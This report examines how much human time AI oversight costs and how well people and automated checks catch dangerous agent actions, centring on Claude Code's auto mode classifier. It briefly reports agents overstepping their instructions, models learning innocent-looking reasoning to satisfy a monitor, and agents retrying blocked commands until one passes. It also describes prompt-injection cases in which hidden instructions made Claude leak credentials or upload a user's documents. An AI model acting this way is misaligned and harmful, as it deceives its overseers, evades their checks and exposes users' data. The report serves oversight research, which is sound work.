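Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, used the same method in simulated tasks such as steering a puck around a barrier. They often started the agent next to the obstacle and hid the penalty for hitting it so that the agent would not learn to stay away. Human oversight took around three hours for the simpler tasks and five hours for a four-legged walker, at about 0.1 seconds per label.

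They also extended the blocker to prevent catastrophes that must be avoided several steps ahead. Their system learns a model of how the environment responds. Before each action, it uses the model to predict the next several steps, and the blocker checks them for a catastrophe. If the blocker finds one, a planner chooses a different action. In their tests, a version of the 2017 scheme worked when a puck could stop at once but not when it needed several steps to brake. The new method kept catastrophes close to zero in both cases.

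Provoking dangerous actions is a good way to save overseers' time in a simulator. On real equipment it also adds risk, because the overseer may miss any of the provoked attempts.

Another option is to call a person only when the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation. If the careful Pong agent spent 95% of its time in familiar, safe situations, 111 days of watching would fall to under six. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot-learning method of this kind, ThriftyDAgger, which asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or the estimated risk of failure is high.

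Safety then depends mainly on the rule for when to call someone. Saunders and colleagues point out that this rule must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. A novelty test might well have flagged the Road Runner agent in its corner, because that part of the screen looked very different. It would be less useful against a dangerous action in a place the agent had visited many times.

### Comparing clips instead of watching

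The same year, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, cut the human hours by giving the person a different task. The person sees two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If R(A) is the total reward it assigns to clip A, the predicted probability that the person prefers A to B is

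P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

A one-point lead means a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead means 95%. The agent then trains on the predicted rewards, which it can collect millions of times without asking a person.

People took three to five seconds per comparison. For a set of simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons, under an hour of work, produced agents nearly as good as those trained on the true score. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons and the results were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. The method also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a scoring formula, with 900 comparisons made in under an hour. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

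The number of comparisons also grows slowly with the length of a run. Christiano and colleagues requested comparisons at a rate inversely proportional to the number of training steps completed, so extending a run from 50 million steps to 100 million adds about as many comparisons as extending it from 25 million to 50 million.

The researchers still had to keep asking for comparisons during training. When they collected all of them at the start, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. The reward model was trained only on clips of early, clumsy play, so it misjudged later behaviour. The same problem occurred in Road Runner, and in both cases someone had to keep adding labels as the agent changed.

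Variants of this method later became a standard part of training chatbots. Its one hour of comparisons can't replace the 4.4 hours of oversight in Pong, because people compare clips of actions the system has already taken. If a robot arm smashes a cup, the cup is broken before anyone marks down the clip. Comparisons provide information about what people want, but a system that can do serious damage while it learns still needs something to block its actions.

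### Taking the controls of a robot

In robot learning, an operator who takes over can prevent an accident and show the robot a better move at the same time. The usual point of comparison is HIL-SERL, a system for real robot arms presented in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The operator first records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task. During training, the operator is on the loop, which means the robot acts without waiting for permission while the operator watches and can take over at any moment with a hand-held controller. The system learns from these corrections as well as from its own attempts.

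Most tasks, such as inserting a memory card into a circuit board, took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt took six hours. Every trained system succeeded in all its test trials, and most tasks had 100 trials. The share of time under human control fell during training and eventually reached zero.

Luo and colleagues also trained three tasks without live corrections, giving the system 200 demonstrations instead. Success fell from 100% to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on assembling a car dashboard, but stayed at 100% on flipping an object in a pan. Corrections seem to matter most when the robot has to keep adjusting to what it sees, and a fast flip leaves little time for that.

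In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. People stepped in when progress had stalled for a while, whereas earlier simulations had assumed that they step in when the robot makes a bad move. The robot's last move before a takeover was about as good as its moves at other times. People's corrections were often worse than what the trained robot would eventually do by itself.

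The moment of such a takeover marks the end of a bad stretch, but not necessarily a dangerous action. A blocker trained on these takeovers might therefore learn to recognize a stuck robot and could miss a sudden collision during smooth progress.

Teegavarapu and colleagues use human corrections as hints about what the robot should try, by adding a small bonus to the reward for each step under human control. If the bonus also raised the estimated value of the moments before a human takes over, the robot would learn to get stuck in order to be rescued. They avoid this by keeping a separate estimate of value that ignores the bonus. On three real-robot tasks, with one operator, the method needed almost 30% less human effort than the alternatives and had success rates 10 to 50% higher.

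The newest systems automate the corrections too. *UniIntervene* (2026) detects when a robot's exploration has become unproductive and steers it back towards a promising state, which reduced human interventions by 57% compared with earlier methods. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) chooses between letting the robot act, guiding it back to the path of a successful demonstration, and running a prepared program for the task. At regular intervals, it also makes the robot work without help to test how much it can now do alone.

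Across five real tasks, people controlled 0.77% of the training steps and average success was 89.67%, compared with 54.03% and 83.67% under HIL-SERL. Some form of assistance still controlled the robot for 56% of the steps, but nearly all of it was automated.

Those percentages measure how long people held the controls, not how long they had to be present. The longest run lasted 131 minutes, and people steered for 0.3% of its steps, or roughly 24 seconds. But Lin and colleagues kept human takeover as a safety measure, mostly for unsafe moves early in training, and someone has to be watching to use it. If all watching time counts, that run took 131 minutes of human time under either method. That time falls only if the operator can safely leave or look after several robots at once, which is the aim of Fleet-DAgger, another method in the *Data Pyramid* survey.

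Some of the human work also shifted to before the run, when someone had to supply the task program and a demonstration. When Lin and colleagues removed the task program, the success rate dropped to zero on both tasks they tried.

### When a person scores every candidate

Interactive evolution is a form of search that needs constant supervision, because a person evaluates the candidates and chooses the parents of each new generation. It suits problems such as interface design, where the user's preferences are hard to write down in advance (*LAPPI*, 2025).

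Even a small search takes a lot of human judging. A person who spends five seconds on each candidate, with 20 candidates per generation, needs about 83 minutes to judge 50 generations.

People also get tired. *QUIVER* (2026) models this by making each demanding question cost more than the one before:

cost of the next question = c × (1 + α × n)

where c is the cost of the first question, n is the number already asked, and α sets how fast fatigue builds up. With α = 0.15, asking 99 such questions costs as much as 827 fresh ones, because the total grows roughly with the square of the number asked. QUIVER's search method takes this into account when it decides whether to ask again. Without fatigue it asked 159 questions of all kinds, and with α = 0.15 it asked 70. The shortfall from the best achievable result rose from zero to 14%, although that figure varied widely over only five runs.

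No real person took part in that experiment, and the fatigue formula is an assumption. The formula also treats tiredness only as a penalty, while a tired judge may answer just as fast and be wrong more often. Losing 14% of the quality to avoid more than half the questions would still be worthwhile in many design problems.

The other way to reduce human hours is to replace the human judge. *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (2026) describes evolving simulated creatures by having an AI model that can interpret images choose between them. The researchers also ran a comparison with human judges, but kept it small because it took time and risked tiring them. They did not treat the human choices as the correct answers, which is reasonable for judgments of taste but would not be for judgments of safety.

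### What companies do with large training runs

At the largest scale, people no longer watch the learning process directly. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the mostly automated layers OpenAI uses to monitor how its models behave inside the company. The first layer consists of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The later layers are, in order, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and human responders. Similar automated checks now approve many of coding agents' actions.

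In this arrangement, the human hours depend on the number of alerts rather than the number of actions. As an invented example, suppose a run produces a million actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and the first monitor catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the safe ones. It would raise about 1,009 alerts a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 84 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven people.

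If a second monitor dismisses 99% of the false alarms and passes on 90% of the real ones, about 18 alerts are left, which one person can deal with in an hour and a half. But only eight of the ten dangerous actions reach that person, because the two monitors' catch rates multiply to 81%. Each extra layer saves human time but can miss some dangerous actions. Responders aim to step in before an incident escalates, so some harmful actions may already have happened when they read the alert.

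Some of the work of supervision has moved from people to computers. In August 2026, the blog thezvi quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to new monitoring systems. The blog also reported that OpenAI had paused its largest reinforcement learning runs until it had better safeguards.

Automated monitors can also fail in the way the first Road Runner blocker did. If a model's reward depends on whether a monitor approves of its written reasoning, training can teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning while it still misbehaves. Keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the reward removes that pressure, but the model then doesn't learn from the monitor, so people have to find and fix the cause of the bad behaviour themselves.

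## Working out what waiting for people does to speed

Watching and labelling take hours of human work. Oversight can also slow a system down while taking little of anyone's time. A ten-second approval holds an agent up for an hour if the person who has to give it is in a meeting. In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of its own workforce that measured this kind of delay. Its figures, with simple arithmetic, help in deciding which delays to cut and which reviews to keep.

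### Anthropic's study of its own staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on personnel records, logs of agent activity, calendars, workplace chat, a staff survey, interviewers' notes on job candidates, and interviews with 17 employees. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were running for six hours for every hour an employee worked. In research teams the ratio was 19 to one, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026). But in interactive sessions, which an employee starts and steers, the agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person's input.

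The six-to-one ratio depends on how Wilmers and colleagues counted hours. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study (Park, 2026), they added up the time of all sub-agents and assumed a 40-hour week for every employee. If staff work longer, the true ratio is lower. The count also leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. If shorter waits count as agent hours and make up 80% of them, the agents actually work only about 1.2 hours per employee hour.

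The 80% is a share of elapsed time, which may include nights and breaks. Suppose an agent works for three and three-quarter hours in total and asks one question, at 6 p.m., which its user answers at 9 a.m. the next day. Waiting takes up 80% of that session, although the user may have needed only a minute to answer. Asking the question before the user went home would have removed nearly all the delay.

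Wilmers and colleagues also estimated that non-technical staff would need about half the working week to read everything their agents write, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the results for several departments, from 12 hours a week in marketing and communications, through 43 in finance and accounting, to 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who read for 40 hours a week would get through 9% of the text. Much of it is probably not worth reading, but 250 words a minute is a speed for reading prose, and finding a mistake in code takes longer.

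Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents, such as monitoring dashboards and agents that review other agents. This "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. These figures count sessions rather than hours. An automated classifier estimated them from 2,000 one-line chat summaries, so the direction is more reliable than the exact figures.

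All of this comes from one company, which makes the agents and had tripled in size within a year. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its models, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. So other companies are making similar changes, but their waiting times could be quite different.

### Faster agents or shorter waits

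Speeding up the agent shortens a session only slightly if most of the session is spent waiting. Suppose the agent works for two hours and waits for eight. Doubling its speed would cut the work to one hour and the session from ten hours to nine, a 10% reduction. If the agent never had to wait, the session would take two hours, an 80% reduction.

More generally, let w be the share of the session spent waiting. If the agent becomes k times as fast, and the waiting shrinks to a fraction m of what it was, then

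new length / old length = m × w + (1 − w) / k

This is a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how little a system gains when only part of it gets faster. If waiting takes up 80% of a session (w = 0.8), halving the waiting shortens the session by 40%, while doubling the agent's speed shortens it by only 10%.

Fivefold is an upper limit, because some of the answers the agent waits for save it work. If an agent that never asked had to do its two hours of work twice, it would be only two and a half times as fast.

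Agents also wait for things other than people. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which agents added 11 features to a phone app in 14.6 hours. Another agent approved the plans, and two AI reviewers checked each change. The model was working for 26% of the night, and much of the remaining time went on tasks such as running tests and building the app. Even an infinitely fast model would have saved less than four hours. A few changes to the set-up doubled the number of features in the next run.

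Approvals are only one reason agents wait for people. In Anthropic's earlier sample of Claude Code turns, 11% of stops were requests for approval, and in most of the others the agent was offering a choice or seeking information. If Anthropic's staff see the same mix, and all stops cause equally long waits, removing approvals would cut the share of session time spent waiting by about nine of its 80 percentage points and make sessions 1.1 times as fast. Halving all the other waits while keeping every approval would make them about 1.55 times as fast. A company that wants speed should therefore start by giving agents the facts they need before the run.

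### How many agents one person can keep busy

A person who supervises several agents can answer one while the others work. Suppose an agent runs for r minutes and then needs s minutes of attention before it can continue. Each round lasts r + s minutes, of which the person is needed for s, so one person can keep at most

(r + s) / s

agents busy. With 20 minutes of running and 4 minutes of attention, the limit is 24 / 4 = 6.

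Six agents would stay fully busy only if each one stopped just as the person finished with the one before. In practice, two sometimes stop at once and one has to wait. At other times no agent is waiting, and the person can't use the gap to answer future requests.

A standard queueing model gives an idea of how quickly the waits grow. It assumes that the person takes requests in order, and that running and review times vary randomly around their averages (strictly, that they follow exponential distributions). With N agents, the probability that n of them are waiting or under review is proportional to N! / (N − n)! × (s / r)ⁿ. For r = 20 and s = 4, the model gives these results:

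| Agents | Share of the person's time taken up | Average wait before the review starts | Requests answered per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.7 minutes | 4.9 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes | 9.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 12.1 |
| 8 | 93% | 10.4 minutes | 13.9 |
| 10 | 98% | 16.7 minutes | 14.7 |

With six agents, the average request waits almost six minutes for a four-minute review. With ten, the person answers about a fifth more requests, but each one waits nearly three times as long. Four agents seems more sensible than six for anyone who wants time to think about an unexpected request.

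The model probably understates the problem because it keeps s fixed. A person with many agents has to remember what each one was doing, which takes time at every switch. If that raises s from four minutes to six, the limit falls from six agents to about four.

Faster agents also reduce the number that one person can keep busy. If the agents need only 10 minutes for the same work, that number falls from six to 3.5, and the person still can't answer more than 15 requests an hour. Giving agents longer tasks helps only if review time doesn't grow in proportion.

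The right remedy depends on what causes the 80% figure. If each agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, it would spend 80% of its time waiting or under review when one person had about 25 agents, and the remedy would be fewer agents per person. A single agent would reach the same share if it ran for five minutes and then produced something that took 20 minutes to read, in which case the remedy would be clearer output.

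Once requests queue up, their order matters. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compares agents to children who all ask with the same urgency, whether they want a juice box opened or have cut a finger. A request to delete a database might therefore wait behind five questions about file names. Some employees have an agent that sorts other agents' requests. This should help with ordinary requests, but a dangerous one can go unread if the sorting agent ranks it low. It is safer to set the priority of certain actions in advance, based on the damage they can do.

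### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth doing if it prevents more loss than it costs. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, d the catch rate, L the loss from a harmful action that goes ahead, and c the cost of one review. The review pays when

p × d × L > c

Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful and would cause a loss of $50,000. Without any review, the average loss is $5 per action. A ten-second review by someone whose time costs $100 an hour costs about $0.28. (All of these figures are invented.)

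The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment caught 45% of forbidden requests with a conventional prompt, which would make each review worth $2.25. People who approve a long series of an agent's actions may catch far fewer. A review is worth $0.68 at a catch rate of 13.6%, which is still more than it costs, but only $0.25 at 5%, which is slightly less. The break-even catch rate is about 5.6%, and few organizations have measured their reviewers' actual rate.

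False alarms add to the cost. If f is the false alarm rate and F is what each false alarm costs, the condition becomes

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F

Suppose each false alarm costs $10 to sort out, which is six minutes of the same person's time. With a 1% false alarm rate, the total cost is $0.38 per review, and the reviewer who catches 13.6% still saves more than they cost. At 5%, the total is $0.78, and that reviewer costs more than they save. Because nearly all actions are harmless, even a small false alarm rate can cost more than the reviewing itself.

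The formula should add the cost of delay to the cost of review. If each request waits six minutes in a queue and an hour of delay costs $6, the queue adds $0.60, about twice the cost of the ten-second review. The delay costs nothing if the agent can do other work while it waits, or if nobody needs the result until later.

Choosing which actions to review matters more than any of these refinements. Reviewing 10,000 actions at $0.28 each costs about $2,800 and, at a catch rate of 13.6%, prevents $6,800 in losses on average. If 9,000 of those actions only read files in an isolated environment and can't do harm, reviewing just the other 1,000 prevents the same losses for $280. The reviewer will probably also catch more of the harmful actions, because they have a tenth as many requests to read.

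A slower review can also save money overall. Hossain and colleagues' best display raised the catch rate from 45% to 76%, while the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. With the same invented losses and wages, the extra 17 seconds cost $0.47 and prevent another $1.55 of loss. The false alarm rate rose from 8% to 14%, which would add $0.60 if each false alarm cost $10. The slower display would still save about $0.48 per review. This is a rough estimate, because people would probably catch a smaller share of harmful requests if only one request in 10,000 were harmful.

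The least certain number in the formula is usually p, the share of actions that are harmful. For the reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, and ignoring false alarms, the review is no longer worthwhile once fewer than about one action in 24,500 is harmful. By the 3/n rule, a company would need to observe about 73,000 actions with no harmful ones to show with 95% confidence that p is that low. A team that drops the review after a month without harmful actions has usually seen far too few actions to know whether it is.

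L can also be misleading if a company counts only its own losses and leaves out those of other people, such as the strangers who received invoices from Bottleneck Labs' agent. Some losses, such as a death, have no agreed price. For those, it makes more sense to set a maximum acceptable risk and check whether the reviews keep the system below it.

### When testing is the slow step

In science, removing a review may save no time, because the work then waits for an experiment. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain as part of a project by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. They also reported having a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and spending substantial time checking what AI produced.

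Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and validation. Their survey relies on scientists' estimates of their own time, which people often misjudge. A longer list of hypotheses can also help a laboratory choose better ones. But the shift they describe fits the way laboratory time limits what AI can save elsewhere. If a project takes ten weeks, seven of them in the laboratory, AI that does everything else instantly makes it only about 1.4 times as fast.

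Scientists also seem to check more where the work is harder. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when a request needed more expertise. The messages don't show checks done at the bench or on paper, so a third may understate how much checking goes on.

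Mathematics is the main exception. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that in mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, the entire workflow can run on a computer, so the search and the decisive check both happen at machine speed. Waiting for a person slows the work there because nothing else holds it up. In a chemistry laboratory with a three-week backlog, by contrast, a day spent reviewing the next batch of experiments delays nothing if the review finishes before the equipment is free.

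The review may speed up discovery. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and AI supplies 100, of which five are correct. If the laboratory picks ten at random each month, it confirms one every two months on average. If a reviewer first discards half of the list without losing any correct hypotheses, the laboratory confirms an average of one a month.

### The pressure to remove reviews

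Much of the pressure to remove reviews arises because managers can read the waiting time off a log, while the losses that reviews prevent may not appear anywhere. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that one Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. Under that sort of pressure, reviewers will tend to approve faster even before anyone formally abolishes a review. The company then still pays for their time but catches a smaller share of errors.

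Some evidence suggests that faster work did not lower quality at Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not. Output rose after adoption, and engineers deleted or reverted agents' code at the same rate as code they had written by hand in the same month and part of the codebase. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study's warning that "tool adoption is not random". The study also did not compare reviewed code with unreviewed code. Deletions and reversions are a reasonable measure of everyday faults, but they would reveal little about a harm that happens once in 10,000 actions.

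Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This gap is important because an idle factory machine has already cost its owner a lot of money, while a waiting agent uses very little computing power. The harm from a delay depends on how soon the work is needed, and a great deal of work isn't needed until tomorrow or next week. In those cases, working more slowly does little harm and gives the person time to read the result properly.

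The argument for speed is stronger when delay does harm. An agent repairing a hospital's booking system or blocking an attack on a network may cause more damage by waiting five minutes than by acting wrongly. In such cases, limiting in advance what the agent can do and letting it proceed is better than keeping an approval step that people will be tempted to rush.

Competition makes it harder for a company to slow down on its own, because it alone falls behind while outsiders share the benefit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public figures on how well people can oversee and intervene in the actions of AI agents, and on the share of AI research that AI carries out. Anthropic expects its own figures to shift if AI companies coordinate on their pace. Publishing such figures could let customers and regulators see whether a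 company had sped up by weakening its reviews, though the competitive pressure would remain.

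## Approving an agent's actions: what prompts catch and what automated checks catch

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users before running most commands. Anthropic began removing most of these reviews in August 2026, and most new sessions now start in "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks commands and blocks those it classes as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment in which paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated check stopped 89%.

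This is strong evidence about commands that look dangerous in themselves, but much weaker evidence about ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target, where the check can use only the information the user has provided.

### Five ways to control a coding agent

The simplest form of oversight is to have the agent ask before every action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent reads project files without asking but waits for approval before most file edits, network connections and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). These prompts can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and linked 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not its effect. For example, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code that file contains.

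**Allow lists** reduce the number of prompts. The user approves a type of command once, and the agent can then repeat it without asking. Some rules cover a single test command, but a rule that allows everything starting with "python" lets the agent run any program it can write. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands, and many had chosen broad rules like this.

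Rules can also cover consequences, which are easier for non-programmers to understand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences, including spending money and deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them later. This group stopped 40% of the unrequested actions, while a group that had no rules and was asked to approve each action individually stopped 60%.

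**An isolated environment**, or sandbox, limits what the agent can reach, regardless of what anyone approves. The agent needs to ask less often because it can do little damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

A sandbox can also stop harm that a person has mistakenly requested. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a security exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that hid, among routine steps, an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeat runs. A check on whether the user wanted the action would have found nothing wrong, because the instruction came from the user. Blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would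 have prevented the leak.

Exceptions to the boundary need as much care as the boundary itself. Anthropic's agent for office work, Claude Cowork, was allowed to contact Anthropic's servers. An outsider showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent use this exception to upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account.

Auto mode runs **an automated check** on each action. The remaining option is **no check**, which Anthropic recommends only inside an isolated environment. Yet a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started without checks before the default changed. For users who would otherwise run without checks, an automated check is an improvement even if it misses a lot.

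These methods work together. When Anthropic launched auto mode, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended running it in an isolated environment.

### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's current documentation, each action goes through the following steps in order:

1. The user's own rules apply first. A "deny" rule blocks the action, and an "ask" rule sends it to the user. Narrow allow rules still work, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as a rule for all Python commands.
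2. Most file reads, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without a check.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, an AI model that either allows the action or blocks it.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands, except simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't get a bad command approved. It also doesn't normally receive the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read. This protects it from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI model will read. The drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier's input may not show whose job it is.

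The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at more length about anything the first flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of an early version on 10,000 real actions from the company's staff. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

The second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the full check could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

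By default, the classifier blocks actions such as running freshly downloaded code, deleting cloud storage in bulk, changing the live systems that customers use, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. A user can lift many of these blocks, but only with specific permission, which normally covers one action. For example, to let the agent force-push (overwrite a project's shared history), the user must name the branch it may overwrite.

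Some blocks stay in place whatever the user says. Anthropic's configuration guide calls them hard denies. The built-in one stops the agent from sending code or secrets to outsiders, and a user who wants to do so anyway must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organizations can add their own hard denies.

A command that would delete something critical, such as the user's home folder, normally bypasses the classifier. In a terminal, the user gets a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and the software blocks the command if nobody answers. This is a sensible default for an agent that works overnight, because the agent can carry on with other tasks and an unanswered prompt doesn't count as consent.

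After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. Without such a limit, an agent could keep trying variations until one got through. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of passing, the agent would succeed within three attempts 30% of the time and within twenty attempts 90% of the time.

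The fallback has two weaknesses. Repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so people who see these prompts may learn to treat them as false alarms. If the agent is running unattended and cannot prompt anyone, it continues without the blocked action, and nobody finds out that it kept trying until they read the record.

### One dangerous command per session

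Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

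The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that testers approved, and allowed only six that testers refused. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

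If either a person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, a catch rate of 89.6%. The classifier alone catches 89.0% and the person alone catches 13.6%, so adding the person to the classifier raises the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

The person adds little partly because people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only six (5.2%) of the 116 it missed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116.

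Those six extra catches require a prompt for every action. In the earlier example of a $50,000 loss once in 10,000 actions, adding a person's approval to the classifier would cost 28 cents per prompt and prevent about three cents of loss.

Letting people overrule blocks could be worse. If testers had reviewed every block and approved at the same rate as before, they would have let through 800 of the 937 commands. People would presumably check a command more carefully if a classifier had flagged it, but Yan's experiment suggests this isn't enough. In a third group, an AI model allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions, and participants still approved 46% of them. Auto mode avoids much of this problem by returning blocked actions to the agent, although users can still approve them afterwards.

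The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue, although those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

### Would people do better on their own projects?

With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points, so chance isn't a serious worry. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, which is a bigger worry. They may reasonably have thought that deleting everything in a temporary environment didn't matter, while a developer who could lose real work has a reason to check. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

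Other experiments have found higher catch rates, under easier conditions:

| Experiment | How common bad requests were | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not given |
| Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers, conventional prompt | Half of all requests | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, 34 participants who approved every action | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |

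Yan's participants read descriptions in everyday language, saw only 18 requests and met a bad one at least every few minutes. In real use, dangerous commands are rare, sessions are long and prompts often show raw code. Anthropic's set-up is closer to real use in those respects, so its figure is probably more accurate for a developer clicking through prompts. It would be a poor guide to how well someone could review a single important change.

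The missing false alarm rate is a more serious gap. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused or auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. The early test found a false alarm rate of 0.4%, but it used different actions and an older classifier.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the product. It chose which commands counted as dangerous and developed the classifier that did well on them. Still, people would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match auto mode. Even with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 76%. It seems safe to conclude that the classifier catches more plainly dangerous commands than a person clicking through prompts, even if the true gap is much smaller than 75 points.

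Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but notes that it still let through 11% of the commands. He worries most about prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned a test of this from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with no checks, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged only 0.09%, or less than one success in 720 attempts, so the test could hardly show whether auto mode helped.

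A more informative test came from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

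### Rules that nobody stated

A command can look ordinary and still be wrong. If a developer asks an agent to delete old files from a range of experiments, and some of those files belong to a colleague, the command to delete the colleague's files looks just like the others.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated checks of three coding agents using deliberately vague requests. Claude Code's check blocked 11 of 24 actions that were out of bounds (46%) and 19 of 52 that were allowed (37%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI's Codex blocked 7% of the out-of-bounds actions and Alibaba's Qwen Code blocked 20%.

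Across the three products, 132 of the 143 bad actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. No classifier could have applied these rules, however capable it was. When the researchers added a sentence saying which files or jobs the agent could touch, Claude Code's check missed only 8% of the same bad actions, and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. (The 42% comes from a repeat of the original test.)

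The agents also behaved better. Yang and colleagues ran 384 complete tasks with the added sentence, and no agent attempted an out-of-bounds action. Claude Code left 94% of tasks in the correct final state, up from 25%. These are best-case results because the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, whereas a real user might forget to mention the colleague.

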